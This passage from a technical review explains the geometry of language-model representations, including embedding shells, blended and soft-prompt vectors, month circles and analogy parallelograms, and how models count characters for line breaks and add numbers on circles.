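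High dimension alone explains the shell, even though it looks like a surface. If each token is the mean plus an offset of length 1 in a nearly random direction, the offsets are almost perpendicular to the mean and to each other. The tokens should then have lengths of about √(1.72² + 1²) = 1.99 and be about √2 = 1.41 apart. The measured average distance between two tokens was 1.42.

GPT-J then received a prompt that asked for a typical definition of a word, with an invented vector in the word's place. At the mean, GPT-J defined the word as a person who is not a member of a group. For 1,000 random points inside the shell, 63% of the definitions were about membership of groups, and another 31% were about being able to do something, making something or being in some state. Farther out, definitions about royalty, religion, holes and small round objects became common.

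The prompt makes GPT-J produce a definition whatever the vector contains, so these generic, recurring definitions may be the model's default output when the vector carries little information. They don't show that GPT-J stores a concept at each distance.

Real words had neighbourhoods within which their definitions survived random displacement. For some words, traces of the definition remained even after displacements of length 4.6. But when the displaced vector was moved back to its original distance from the mean, almost no trace remained beyond a distance of about 1 from the token.

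Dot products may explain this result. A random displacement is nearly perpendicular to the directions that identify the word, so it barely changes the vector's dot products with them. Moving the vector back into the shell shrinks the word's own offset to about a fifth of its size but leaves the shared mean unchanged.

### Halfway between two words

A weighted average of two embedding vectors is a better test of whether in-between vectors have in-between meanings than a random point, which isn't between any particular words. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) points out that a midpoint exists even between one of Bach's Goldberg Variations and a Byzantine emperor. Such a point becomes relevant if, for example, later computation uses it or it systematically changes the output.

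Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, blended the vectors for "apples" and "bananas". When they asked Llama 3 whether the blend was red, the answer changed smoothly from yes to no as the share of "bananas" grew. The model classified every blend as a fruit. When they asked for the blend's most common colour, "green" was the top answer for some intermediate blends in Llama 3, Mistral and the first Gemma, and to some extent in Gemma 2.

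Marro and colleagues conclude that these models represent a fruit between apples and bananas that is neither red nor yellow. A simpler explanation is that apples and bananas can both be green, and averaging logits favours answers that fit both cases, as with "the" between the "Paris" and "Berlin" contexts. Suppose apples are red with 80% probability, green with 19% and yellow with 1%, while bananas are yellow with 80%, green with 19% and red with 1%. Averaging the logits gives "green" a probability of 52%. They blended the inputs rather than the logits, so this explanation also needs testing.

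A smooth change in the answer is also weak evidence of an in-between meaning, because a transformer is a continuous function and its output can't jump. The speed of the change is better evidence. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) gradually moved the vectors of one instruction towards those of another in Qwen3-4B. The output changed slowly near the familiar instruction and much faster in the transition between tasks.

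*The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models* (Backour, 2026) found very sharp transitions. It tested vectors that mixed three tokens, such as half "blood", a quarter "grass" and a quarter "sky". Averaged over six such triples and ten wordings of the question, the model gave 99.5% of the probability to the colour of the largest component ("red" in this example), rather than the 50% that its share of the mixture might suggest.

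Softmax could produce part of this result even if the model preserved the blend perfectly. If each word gives its own colour a logit of 12 and the others 0, blending the logits in proportion gives 6, 3 and 3, which softmax turns into 91% for red. Backour therefore also measured the vectors inside the model. Let h(w) be the residual vector when the first of two words has weight w. Its position between the two pure cases is

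α(w) = (h(w) − h(0))·(h(1) − h(0)) / |h(1) − h(0)|²

If the model preserves the blend, α equals w. Backour's score is 1 in that case and 0 if α jumps from 0 to 1 at the halfway point. These are the scores at the final layer for 1,000 pairs such as "lava" and "fridge", compared with untrained copies of the same networks:

| Model | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.632 | 0.818 |
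| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.130 | 0.611 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.475 | 0.765 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.160 | 0.569 |

The architecture distorts blends somewhat, but training makes the distortion much worse, especially in larger models. For these questions, models treat most points on the line between two words as one word or the other. The test covers only word pairs with clearly different answers, so blends of closer words might behave differently.

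### Blends as reasoning steps

This matters for methods that let a model reason with vectors instead of words. Normally a model picks one token at each step and discards the alternatives. Soft Thinking instead gives the model the average of all embedding vectors, weighted by its predicted probabilities, as the next input. This is meant to let the model follow several lines of reasoning at once.

*SofT-GRPO* (2025) suggests that models can process these blends without further training because the blends stay within the convex hull of the embedding vectors. But the hull also contains points far from every token. It includes the mean of the whole table, for which GPT-J produced its definition about not belonging to a group. *SofT-GRPO* also reports that reasoning can degrade when a blend is unlike the model's usual inputs.

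Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, compared QwQ-32B's predictions at nearly a million reasoning steps when its input was the blend, the blend's top token alone or its second token alone. Predictions from the blend almost matched those from the top token and often had almost nothing in common with those from the second. Averaged over eight benchmarks, Soft Thinking scored 2.3 to 6.4 percentage points below ordinary sampling in the three models they tested.

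The near match is weak evidence about evenly mixed vectors, because most of these blends were barely mixed. In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) measured an average entropy of 0.18 nats for the blending weights in the same model, roughly that of a 95/5 split between two tokens. Wu and colleagues also ran a fairer test with 60/40 blends of tokens that led to different continuations. When they applied the output layer to the residual vectors at each depth, signs of both tokens grew over the first two or three layers, then the first token became dominant and the second faded.

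Backour shows that repeated steps would destroy a blend even in a model that preserved it perfectly within each step. Suppose two tokens compete, and let u be the first token's share minus the second's. If neither token has an overall advantage, the next value is

u(next) = tanh(Lu/2)

where L measures how differently the two tokens rank their successors. With L = 4, a 60/40 blend becomes 69/31, then 82/18, then 93/7. With L = 1 it becomes 55/45, then 52/48. Above L = 2 the majority takes over, and below it all blends drift towards an even split, so in both cases the original proportions disappear. In Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B, L was mostly above 2.

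Several methods adjust the blend. Wu and colleagues add random noise to the weights, which raises scores above both plain Soft Thinking and ordinary reasoning. *Text Generation Beyond Discrete Token Sampling* (2025) combines the sampled token with the full distribution. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) trains models by reinforcement learning on noisy blends, but the trained models do best when they go back to ordinary tokens.

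Another method, Coconut, feeds the model's final residual vector back as the next input, without going through the token table. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested it on puzzles that require following a chain of invented facts. In pretrained models fine-tuned with Coconut, removing these vector steps lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point, so the models had learned to answer without them.

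Small models trained from scratch on the puzzles did depend on the vector steps. Without them, a two-layer model's accuracy fell from 94.5% to 13.8%. Its intermediate vectors assigned the most probability to the correct next step but still assigned a substantial share to the alternatives. A transformer can therefore represent several possibilities in one vector, but ordinary pretraining doesn't seem to teach it to do so with blended inputs.

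### Learned vectors far from every token

A soft prompt is a short series of vectors placed before the text. Training adjusts these vectors to improve performance on a task while the model's weights stay fixed, so they can end up anywhere in the space. Interpreting them by looking up the nearest tokens usually fails. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025) reports that converting a soft prompt back into tokens loses the entire gain in performance. *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (2026) describes a 2022 finding by Khashabi and others that the nearest tokens can contradict the task.

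A soft prompt's effect on the model's output is a better guide to what it has learned than the words nearest to its vectors. *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (2026) trained a soft prompt to make one model imitate another that reinforcement learning had improved at mathematics. The prompt lowered the KL divergence between the two models' predictions from 0.225 to 0.030. The nearest words didn't reveal what it had learned, but the model became more likely to write "But" and "Check" and to question its intermediate results.

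Some effects of soft prompts don't depend on training. *From Noise to Diversity* (2026) found that random vectors placed in the input made the first predictions less certain, much as trained soft prompts did. Soft prompts also seem to work differently from written instructions. *The Geometry of Prompting* (2025) found that soft prompts left the middle layers almost unchanged and acted mainly in the later ones.

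Nearest neighbours do help interpret learned vectors in one case, which involves models that take both images and text. In *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), researchers trained soft prompts to detect a class of object without naming it in the query. The learned vectors ended up closest to image patches of that object, but their nearest text tokens changed little during training, so a search limited to text would have missed what the vectors represented.

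Speech provides the clearest evidence that a usable input need not be near any token. In *Are All Models Multimodal?*, Kielian, Dodhia and colleagues (2026) trained a single linear layer, with normalisation before and after it, to turn a speech encoder's output into input vectors for a language model. They left the encoder and the language model unchanged. Gemma-3-4B got 2.98% of words wrong when transcribing clean recordings, compared with 4.05% for the speech model's own decoder.

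In Gemma-2-2B, they found a median cosine of 0.12 to 0.135 between a speech vector and its nearest token, compared with 0.628 between a token and its nearest other token. A random direction in the same 2,304 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.09 with its nearest token, so the speech vectors are hardly closer to the vocabulary than random directions are. The speech vectors also vary mostly along directions in which tokens vary little, so they aren't blends of a few words.

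Being near tokens didn't make a vector readable either. Kielian and colleagues used maps fitted on shared vocabulary to carry speech vectors from one language model to another. One type of map brought the vectors about as close to the second model's tokens as those tokens are to each other. Yet the second model got fewer than half the words right in every recording. A map trained on the speech vectors worked, with an error rate of 3.22% for the best pair of models.

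## Why months form circles and analogies form parallelograms

Small groups of related words often form regular shapes, although the embedding table as a whole does not seem to lie on one smooth surface. The months form a circle, and "man", "woman", "king" and "queen" roughly form a parallelogram. Both shapes also appear in systems much simpler than a language model, where we can work out what produces them.

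### The analogy test

The parallelogram became famous through word2vec. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) trained one small model to predict a word from its neighbours and another, called skip-gram, to predict the neighbours from the word. To answer "man is to king as woman is to what?", they computed king − man + woman and looked for the word whose vector had the highest cosine with the result. If the four words' vectors form an exact parallelogram, the result is the vector for "queen".

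The test had 8,869 questions about meaning, such as capitals and currencies, and 10,675 about grammar, such as plurals and past tenses. Skip-gram vectors with 640 numbers each gave exactly the right word for 55% of the meaning questions and 59% of the grammar questions.

The search for the word that completes an analogy skipped the three words in the question, and much of its success depended on this rule. *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (Linzen, 2016) removed the rule and found that in 93% of cases the nearest word was the last of the three given words, such as "scream" in "debug is to debugging as scream is to what?". *Fair is Better than Sensational* (Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot, 2019) found that accuracy on the original test fell from 74% to 21% when the search could return words from the question.

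A two-dimensional example shows how excluding the input words helps. Put "scream" at (0, 0) and "screaming" at (1, 2), and suppose the step from "debug" to "debugging" is (1, 0). Adding this step to "scream" gives (1, 0), which is 1 away from "scream" and 2 away from "screaming". With "scream" excluded, "screaming" is the answer unless another word is closer than 2. A step in the opposite direction gives (−1, 0), which is 2.8 from "screaming", but "screaming" may still be closer than any unrelated word. Linzen found this effect in real vectors. For plurals, taking the nearest neighbour of the singular gave the right answer 70% of the time, and stepping in the opposite direction still gave it 45% of the time.

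The step helps, since the full method scored 60% overall, 36 points more than the nearest neighbour alone. But it can't be the same for every pair. If the step from city to state were always identical, all the cities in Illinois would have the same vector. When Linzen reversed these questions, giving the state and asking for the city, accuracy fell from 69% to 17%.

The rule also produced misleading evidence of bias. For "he is to doctor as she is to what?", the standard search returns "nurse", and people have often cited such answers as proof of gender stereotypes in word vectors. But the rule prevents the search from returning "doctor", and when Nissim and colleagues lifted the rule, that was the answer they got. They agree that word vectors contain human biases but consider analogies a poor way to measure them.

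Comparing the steps directly avoids the problem. Park, Choe and Veitch did this for word pairs in LLaMA-2 and found that the steps mostly shared a direction. The parallelograms are therefore approximate, but they are not just a product of the search.

### Independent attributes give parallelograms

Word2vec learns only from which words appear near each other. A common measure of this is pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

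PMI(i, j) = log [P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))]

The fraction is how often two words appear together divided by how often they would by chance. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) assumes that each word has a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as female or royal, and that each attribute affects this fraction independently.

Suppose that two words of the same gender appear together 1.5 times as often as chance, and two of different genders 0.5 times as often. For royalty, let the factors be 1.8 and 0.2. Since the attributes act independently, we multiply the factors, so "king" and "queen" get 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9:

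| | king | queen | man | woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | 2.7 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| queen | 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| man | 0.3 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| woman | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

Dividing the row for "king" by the row for "man" gives 9, 9, 1/9 and 1/9. Dividing "queen" by "woman" gives the same four numbers. Logarithms turn equal ratios into equal differences, so in the PMI table king − man equals queen − woman, and the four rows form an exact parallelogram. The rows don't form a parallelogram in the raw table, because the first entries of "king" and "man" differ by 2.4, while those of "queen" and "woman" differ by 0.8.

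A full row has one number for every word in the vocabulary, so an embedding has to compress it. The standard method uses the table's eigenvectors, which are lists of numbers that keep their proportions when we multiply them by the table. The factor by which an eigenvector grows or shrinks is its eigenvalue. The embedding keeps the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. A word's coordinate along each one is the word's entry in that eigenvector times the square root of the eigenvalue.

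With d attributes, the PMI table in this theory has at most d + 1 nonzero eigenvalues. Their eigenvectors are weighted sums of the attributes plus a constant, so analogies still form parallelograms after the table is compressed. The raw table also has weaker eigenvectors that represent products of attributes, such as being both female and royal. These distort the parallelograms once the embedding has enough dimensions to include them. As the theory predicts, vectors built from Wikipedia's PMI table solved more analogies than vectors built from the raw table.

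The theory also explains why analogies still worked after Chiang and others, in a 2020 experiment, removed from the training text all sentences that contained both words of a pair such as "king" and "queen". With 8 attributes there are 256 possible words, so the table has 65,536 entries. Only 256 of those entries are for pairs that differ in gender alone, and the rest still carry information about gender. Korchinski and colleagues confirmed this on Wikipedia by setting the entries for such pairs to zero, which barely lowered accuracy.

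An earlier explanation, *A Latent Variable Model Approach to PMI-based Word Embeddings* (2015), describes text as generated by a random walk through a space of topics. Korchinski and colleagues object that the symmetry it assumes would make all the meaningful eigenvalues equal, whereas those measured on Wikipedia vary widely.

Their own theory is also an idealisation. It assumes that each word has a single list of attributes, but a word like "bank" has several meanings. It also assumes that word2vec follows the PMI table, which is only roughly true. *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* (2021) compared words' actual vectors with those predicted by a linear map from PMI and found correlations of only about 0.55 for many words.

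### Four seasons on a circle

Time of year changes gradually and then repeats, so it has no yes-or-no values. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to such cases. It starts from an earlier result that models like word2vec learn the leading eigenvectors of a table very close to PMI. Each entry is the frequency with which two words appear together minus the frequency expected by chance, divided by the average of the two frequencies. A pair that appears together twice as often as chance gets 0.67, while its PMI is 0.69.

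Their central observation is that the entry for two months depends mostly on the interval between them. January and February have about the same value as November and December. Each row of the table is then the previous row shifted by one place, a pattern that mathematicians call circulant. Four seasons are enough to show what follows. Suppose each season has a similarity of 1 with itself, 0.5 with its neighbours and 0.2 with the opposite season:

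| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Spring | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Summer | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Autumn | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

To check that (1, 0, −1, 0) is an eigenvector, multiply each row by it. The row for winter gives 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, spring gives 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, summer gives −0.8 and autumn gives 0. The result is 0.8 times the original list, so the eigenvalue is 0.8. The full set is:

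| Winter, spring, summer, autumn | Eigenvalue | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2.2 | constant |
| (1, 0, −1, 0) | 0.8 | cosine, one cycle a year |
| (0, 1, 0, −1) | 0.8 | sine, one cycle a year |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0.2 | two cycles a year |

The constant eigenvector gives every season the same coordinate, so it disappears when we subtract the mean. The next two put winter at (0.63, 0), spring at (0, 0.63), summer at (−0.63, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.63), so the seasons lie on a circle in calendar order. The last eigenvector raises winter and summer by 0.22 and lowers spring and autumn by the same amount, so in three dimensions the circle bends into a saddle, which researchers compare to a Pringle.

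The seasons form a circle only because neighbouring seasons are more similar than opposite ones. If every pair had a similarity of 0.5, the last three eigenvalues would all be 0.5, and the seasons would form the corners of a tetrahedron, in no particular order.

With twelve months, the eigenvectors are waves with one, two, three or more cycles a year. Waves appear because shifting the calendar by a month leaves the table unchanged, so the shift turns each eigenvector into one with the same eigenvalue. A shifted sine wave is a mixture of a sine and a cosine with the same number of cycles. The sine and cosine therefore share an eigenvalue, and together they place the months on a circle.

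In Wikipedia, similarity falls roughly exponentially with the interval. For many evenly spaced words, the circle with n cycles then has a radius proportional to

√(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²))

where σ is the interval, in half-years, over which similarity falls to about 37%. If σ is 1, the circle with two cycles has about half the radius of the circle with one, and the circle with three has about a third. A plot of the two largest components therefore shows a simple loop, and the finer structure appears only in further dimensions.

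In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) checked the assumption on a 17-million-token sample of Wikipedia. The interval between two months explained 87% of the variation in their table. On the main circle, neighbouring months were a median of 31° apart, compared with 30° for even spacing.

### Years, places and linear probes

Years form an open sequence, since 2020 does not lead back to 1700 as December leads back to January. The eigenvectors are still waves, but unlike those for months, they don't complete a whole number of cycles. The slowest wave roughly separates early years from late ones, and the next separates the middle from both ends. Together they form an open arc, and the faster waves add bends that earlier researchers called ripples.

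Karkada and colleagues found the predicted curves in Wikipedia embeddings for the years from 1700 to 2020. The curves have kinks at the two world wars, because Wikipedia discusses those years so much that they are not interchangeable with other years.

The waves also explain why linear probes can read dates and coordinates from a model's vectors, as Gurnee and Tegmark reported in 2024. Such a result seems to suggest that the model stores a straight timeline or a flat map. But a linear probe computes a weighted sum, and a weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line. For a position x between −1 and 1,

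x = (2/π) (sin πx − ½ sin 2πx + ⅓ sin 3πx − …)

The first sine wave accounts for 61% of the variance in x, the first three for 83% and the first ten for 94%. A probe can therefore recover dates quite accurately from a strongly curved arrangement. Karkada and colleagues trained probes on 60 of the years between 1900 and 2020 and tested them on the others. As they gave the probes more components, the training error fell at about the predicted rate.

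The prediction for places assumes that the entry for two US states depends only on the distance between their centres. The main components should then change gradually across the map, and they did in Wikipedia embeddings, in the text-embedding model EmbeddingGemma and in the residual vectors of Gemma 2 2B. Gemma 2 2B also showed the predicted shapes for months and years.

The match in Gemma is less clean than in the word embeddings. For the states, the researchers left out the largest component because it mainly separated two-token names, such as "New York", from the rest. Gemma also splits numbers into digits, so years with the same last digits, such as 1735 and 1835, have similar vectors.

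The proofs cover only word embeddings, so the agreement has been observed in language models but not proved. *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) partly connects the two. It analyzes a table with a row for each word and a column for each context. Each entry is 1 if the word follows the context in the training text and 0 otherwise, and each column's average is then subtracted. According to its analysis, next-token training makes the final states and output vectors reproduce the main components of this table, and the strongest components emerge first. In a small artificial dataset about organisms, the first component separated plants from animals, and the second separated mammals from other animals.

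Their analysis treats the final state for each context as a vector that training can set freely, and it assumes at least as many dimensions as tokens, which real models don't have. It also doesn't cover the middle layers, where researchers have found many of the circles.

### The circle without the months' own statistics

If the circle comes from how often months appear together, removing that information should destroy it. Karkada and colleagues tested this on a Wikipedia table of 25,000 words. They set every entry for a pair of months to zero, as if months appeared together only by chance, which stands in for deleting all sentences that mention two months. They then computed embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and their dot products closely matched the entries that the researchers had removed. (They left "May" out when choosing the axes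 of the plot because it is also a common verb.)

They attribute this to the many other words whose use depends on the season. "Ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", while "beach" appears more often with "August". "December" and "January" therefore appear with thousands of other words at similar rates, even if they never appear with each other. The experiment changed only 144 of 625 million entries, too few to affect the leading eigenvectors much.

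This explanation depends on compression. In the simplified theory, an embedding with as many dimensions as words would reproduce every entry, including the zeros, and lose the circle. An embedding with fewer dimensions keeps only patterns that many words share, and the seasonal pattern fills in the missing entries.

Two smaller tests support the explanation. The circle reappeared when the table contained only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, with the months' own entries still at zero. When the number words from "one" to "seventeen" replaced the seasonal words, the months came out in the wrong order. The same idea explains why analogies still work after their own word pairs are removed.

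This result implies that the circle depends on how the whole vocabulary relates to the time of year, not on sentences that list the months in order. A researcher therefore couldn't remove the circle from a model by filtering out those sentences.

### From months to chords and stars

Storan and colleagues prove that the result for calendar shifts extends to any finite group of changes, and to continuous groups such as the rotations of a sphere. If applying the same change to both words of every pair leaves the table unchanged, the symmetry determines which patterns can be eigenvectors, and the text determines only how strong each pattern is.

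The musical example uses the 24 major and minor chords in 371 Bach chorales. Chords can be transposed, which moves them all up by the same number of semitones, or inverted, which exchanges major and minor chords. Averaging the chord table over all such changes kept 82% of its variation, and none of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords kept nearly as much. The theory predicts two interleaved circles, one of major chords and one of minor chords. In the leading pair of dimensions, the chords follow the circle of fifths, a standard arrangement in which C is next to G. The predicted positions had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 with the actual embeddings.

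They also reanalysed Berdnikov and Liokumovich's finding that language models place 188 stars and constellations on a sphere that matches the sky. If the similarity of two objects depends only on the angle between them, the components should be spherical harmonics, the sphere's equivalent of sine and cosine waves. The three that vary most slowly give an object's position on the sphere, and the next five vary twice as fast. The components appeared in this order in five of seven models.

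This result is weaker evidence about where the geometry comes from than the Wikipedia experiments are. Storan and colleagues did not have the models' training text, so they used dot products between the models' own vectors in place of word statistics. If those dot products depend mainly on the angle between objects, the harmonics follow mathematically, whatever caused the dependence. A model could also have learned the positions from star catalogues that list coordinates.

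Their direct evidence from text comes from four stargazing guides with 131,000 tokens in total. Embeddings from these guides had an average cosine of 0.55 with the true positions, compared with 0.22 for shuffled ones. But the researchers had picked the guides from 24 astronomy books because they mentioned objects together that are close together in the sky, and this selection made a sphere more likely. In the much larger Wikipedia sample, word statistics had almost no relation to positions in the sky. Simulations suggested that 32 to 64 times as much text like the guides would produce a sphere as clear as the one in Mistral Large 2, and a large model may well have been trained on that much.

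### What a predicted shape is evidence for

Suppose a researcher finds the month circle in a language model and proposes that the model answers "What is six months after August?" by rotating halfway around it. The circle hardly supports this proposal, because we would be about as likely to find it if the model answered in some other way or couldn't answer at all. A table of Wikipedia word counts also produces the circle, without performing any task.

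The proposal was wrong for at least one model. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B represents the months as a circle at the input, but adds 6 and 8 to get 14 before converting that to February.

The same reasoning applies to the other shapes. The parallelogram that includes "king" and "queen" doesn't show that a model subtracts and adds those vectors when it answers a question, nor does a probe that reads latitude from city names show that the model uses an internal map. Word embeddings trained on similar text are a useful baseline for shapes like these, much as random vectors were for right angles and polytopes.

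A departure from that baseline is more informative about the network. When Gemma 2 2B receives only the word "May", its vector lies off the circle in every layer, as it does in word embeddings. In the prompt "The month of the year is May", the vector moves towards its place on the circle through the layers. A fixed vector for each word couldn't change with the prompt, so the model must be using the context to select the meaning. This isn't evidence that any later step uses the circle.

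However, a model can still use a shape that arose from text statistics. If a circle or a line in the token vectors helps predict the next token, training can adapt the weights of later layers to use it. Karkada and colleagues say that representations matter because models exploit their geometry, and they cite a model that uses character counts arranged on a curve to decide where to break a line. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites both work that traces such shapes to text statistics and experiments in which moving vectors along them systematically changed a model's behaviour. Only experiments of this second kind can show whether a particular model uses a shape.

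## When the computation acts on the shape

Researchers can test whether a model answers "What day is two days after Monday?" by moving around a circle of weekdays. While the model runs, they replace the vector for Monday with the one for Tuesday and leave the text unchanged. If the model uses the circle, its answer should change from Wednesday to Thursday. They also need a control, such as a change of the same size in a random direction, because any large enough change to the vector can alter the answer.

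A successful swap shows that the model reads the day from the part of the vector the researchers changed. But the swap would also succeed if the seven vectors pointed in unrelated directions and the model looked up each answer separately. To show that the arrangement matters, an experiment has to test how the points relate to each other. Researchers can move the vector to a point between two days, scramble the order of the days on the circle, or find the weights that turn one position into another.

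### Counting characters to the end of a line

Emails, source code and scanned articles often have lines of a fixed width. A model that continues such text has to predict where each line ends, even though it receives tokens rather than characters. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In the paper's main example, lines have at most 50 characters, the current line has reached 42, and the next word is "aluminum". The word and the space before it need nine characters, but only eight remain, so the model should start a new line.

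They wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the layer-2 residual vectors for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages form a twisting curve, and six directions account for 95% of their variance.

A linear probe also predicts the count from the residual vectors, with an R² of 0.985. If the counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, the typical error would be about five characters. As with years, a good linear fit doesn't mean the model stores the count on a straight line.

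The curve needs only a few dimensions and still keeps neighbouring counts apart, because it bends back and forth. Vectors for nearby counts are similar, vectors for counts further apart have negative cosines, and at still larger separations the cosines are positive again. A straight line would suit the model badly. Normalisation removes length, so all counts on a ray from the origin would become indistinguishable. If the line missed the origin, its points would span less than 180° as seen from there, which leaves little room for 150 counts. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would separate them but take up 150 dimensions.

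Gurnee and colleagues ran two tests of whether the model uses these directions. First, they removed the count directions from the residual vectors at one early layer. This raised the loss much more than removing the same number of random directions, but only where the next token was a line break. Second, in the "aluminum" example, they subtracted the average vector for a count of 42 and added the average vector for another count at the last two tokens in three neighbouring early layers. Changing only the six main dimensions was enough to control whether the model predicted a line break.

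Both experiments show that the model reads the count from this subspace. The evidence that it uses the shape of the curve comes from the attention heads that compare the count with the width of the line. These heads compute a query from the current count and a key from the line width, which the model stores at the previous line break. As a simplification, suppose that count i lies at an angle of 2i degrees on a circle and width k at 2k degrees. If the head's weights also turn the query forward by 16°, the score is

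score = cos(2° × (k − i − 8))

The score is highest when eight characters remain, whatever the width. For a width of 50, it is 1 at a count of 42 and 0.72 at a count of 20, so the peak is broad. A second circle with 10° per character, turned by 80°, gives 1 and −0.77 for the same two counts. Averaging the scores from the two circles gives 1 and about −0.02, so the extra dimensions sharpen the peak. If the model stored each count as a single number, the head could only multiply count and width, and the product would keep growing with the count instead of peaking near the end of the line.

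The trained heads behave much like this. In the residual stream, the directions for count i and width k match best when i equals k, with a cosine of at most about 0.25. After one head's weights transform them, they match best when i is slightly less than k, and the cosine is close to 1. The weights of a random head in the same layer produce almost no such pattern. The exact cosine between queries and keys depends on the head's arbitrary coordinates, but the attention pattern doesn't. On real text, each of these heads attends to the previous line break most strongly at its own distance from the end of the line.

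Using several heads helps because one head alone gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. The other heads turn the curve by different amounts, and the sum of their outputs traces a new curve, mostly in two dimensions, that separates all the values. Replacing the model's position on this new curve also changed its prediction of a line break.

The model then has to compare the number of characters remaining with the length of the next word. Suppose the characters remaining lie along one axis and the word's length, including the space before it, lies along another. With 8 characters remaining, "aluminum" gives (8, 9) and "tin" gives (8, 4). The dot product with (−1, 1) is 1 for "aluminum", which doesn't fit, and −4 for "tin", which does. If both quantities were added along the same axis, "aluminum" with 8 characters remaining and "tin" with 13 would both give 17, although only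 "tin" fits.

In the model's late layers, Gurnee and colleagues found the two quantities in nearly perpendicular subspaces. A plane fitted to the average vectors separated real line breaks from other tokens with an AUC of 0.91, meaning it ranked a random line break above a random other token 91% of the time. This is weaker evidence than the results for the attention heads, because the researchers fitted the plane themselves and unrelated directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. They also expect the full mechanism to be more complicated, since many words consist of several tokens.

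Several attention heads in the first two layers produce the character count. Roughly, each head estimates how many tokens have followed the last line break, multiplies by the average of about four characters per token, and corrects for unusually long or short tokens. In the first layer, each head's output lies almost along a single ray, so the curve appears only when the outputs are added.

This account led to a prediction about which texts would disrupt the model's line-break predictions. Some of the counting heads attend to the previous line break, but in listings of code changes they attend to the marker "@@" instead. Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" example without changing the line's length drew the heads' attention to the marker and disrupted the model's prediction of a line break. Most of the 180 two-character strings tested lowered the probability of a line break only moderately.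 The few that disrupted the prediction were mostly code symbols, and strings that drew more attention away from the previous line break tended to have larger effects. Gurnee and colleagues compare this to a visual illusion. The result supports their explanation of how the model counts, but it doesn't test the shape of the curve.

### Addition on circles

A circle can also be used to add numbers. If the digits 0 to 9 are spaced 36° apart around a circle, starting with 0 at 0°, then 7 is at 252° and 8 is at 288°. These angles add up to 540°, which is the same position as 180°. The digit there is 5, the last digit of 7 + 8.

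A network stores coordinates instead of angles, so it needs a formula that combines them:

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b

The coordinates of 7 are (−0.31, −0.95) and those of 8 are (0.31, −0.95). The formulas give (−1, 0), again the position of 5. They require multiplying a coordinate of one number by a coordinate of the other.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for this method in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They described each number by its position on what they call a generalised helix, which combines a straight line with four circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The circle of 100 gives a number's approximate size, and the other circles help to tell neighbours apart. For example, 14 and 15 are only 3.6° apart on the circle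 of 100 but on opposite sides of the circle of 2.

To test the helix, they ran the model on a sum with a different first number and replaced the residual vector at that number with the helix's approximation of the original. They then measured how far the logit of the original answer rose. For comparison, they used the actual vector, its nine main directions of variation, the circles without the line, and a polynomial with as many terms as the helix. The table gives each approximation's largest effect at any layer of GPT-J, as a percentage of the actual vector's largest effect:

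| Task | Helix | Circles only | Main directions | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 86% | 82% | 74% | 37% |
| a − 23 | 95% | 88% | 83% | 39% |
| a × 1.5 | 66% | 62% | 85% | 62% |

For addition, the helix did better than all three alternatives. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no relevant effect, so the result depends on the numbers being in the right order. This is good evidence that the model uses the helix when it adds. For multiplication by 1.5, the main directions did better than the helix, so the vectors must contain further structure that the model uses for this task.

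There is less evidence about how the model combines the two numbers. In GPT-J, the vector at the end of the problem fits a helix for the sum. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build most of this helix, and later MLPs convert it into an answer. But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find the multiplication step in the model. They also found that the helix for the sum had less effect in Llama-3.1-8B than in the other models.

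Feucht and colleagues studied how Llama-3.1-8B does addition, including in questions about months, where the model adds ordinary numbers instead of moving around the month circle. They identified 28 neurons in the layer 18 MLP, about 0.2% of its neurons, that form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, but not 12. Removing these neurons lowered accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. Removing all the other neurons in that MLP lowered it only to 86%.

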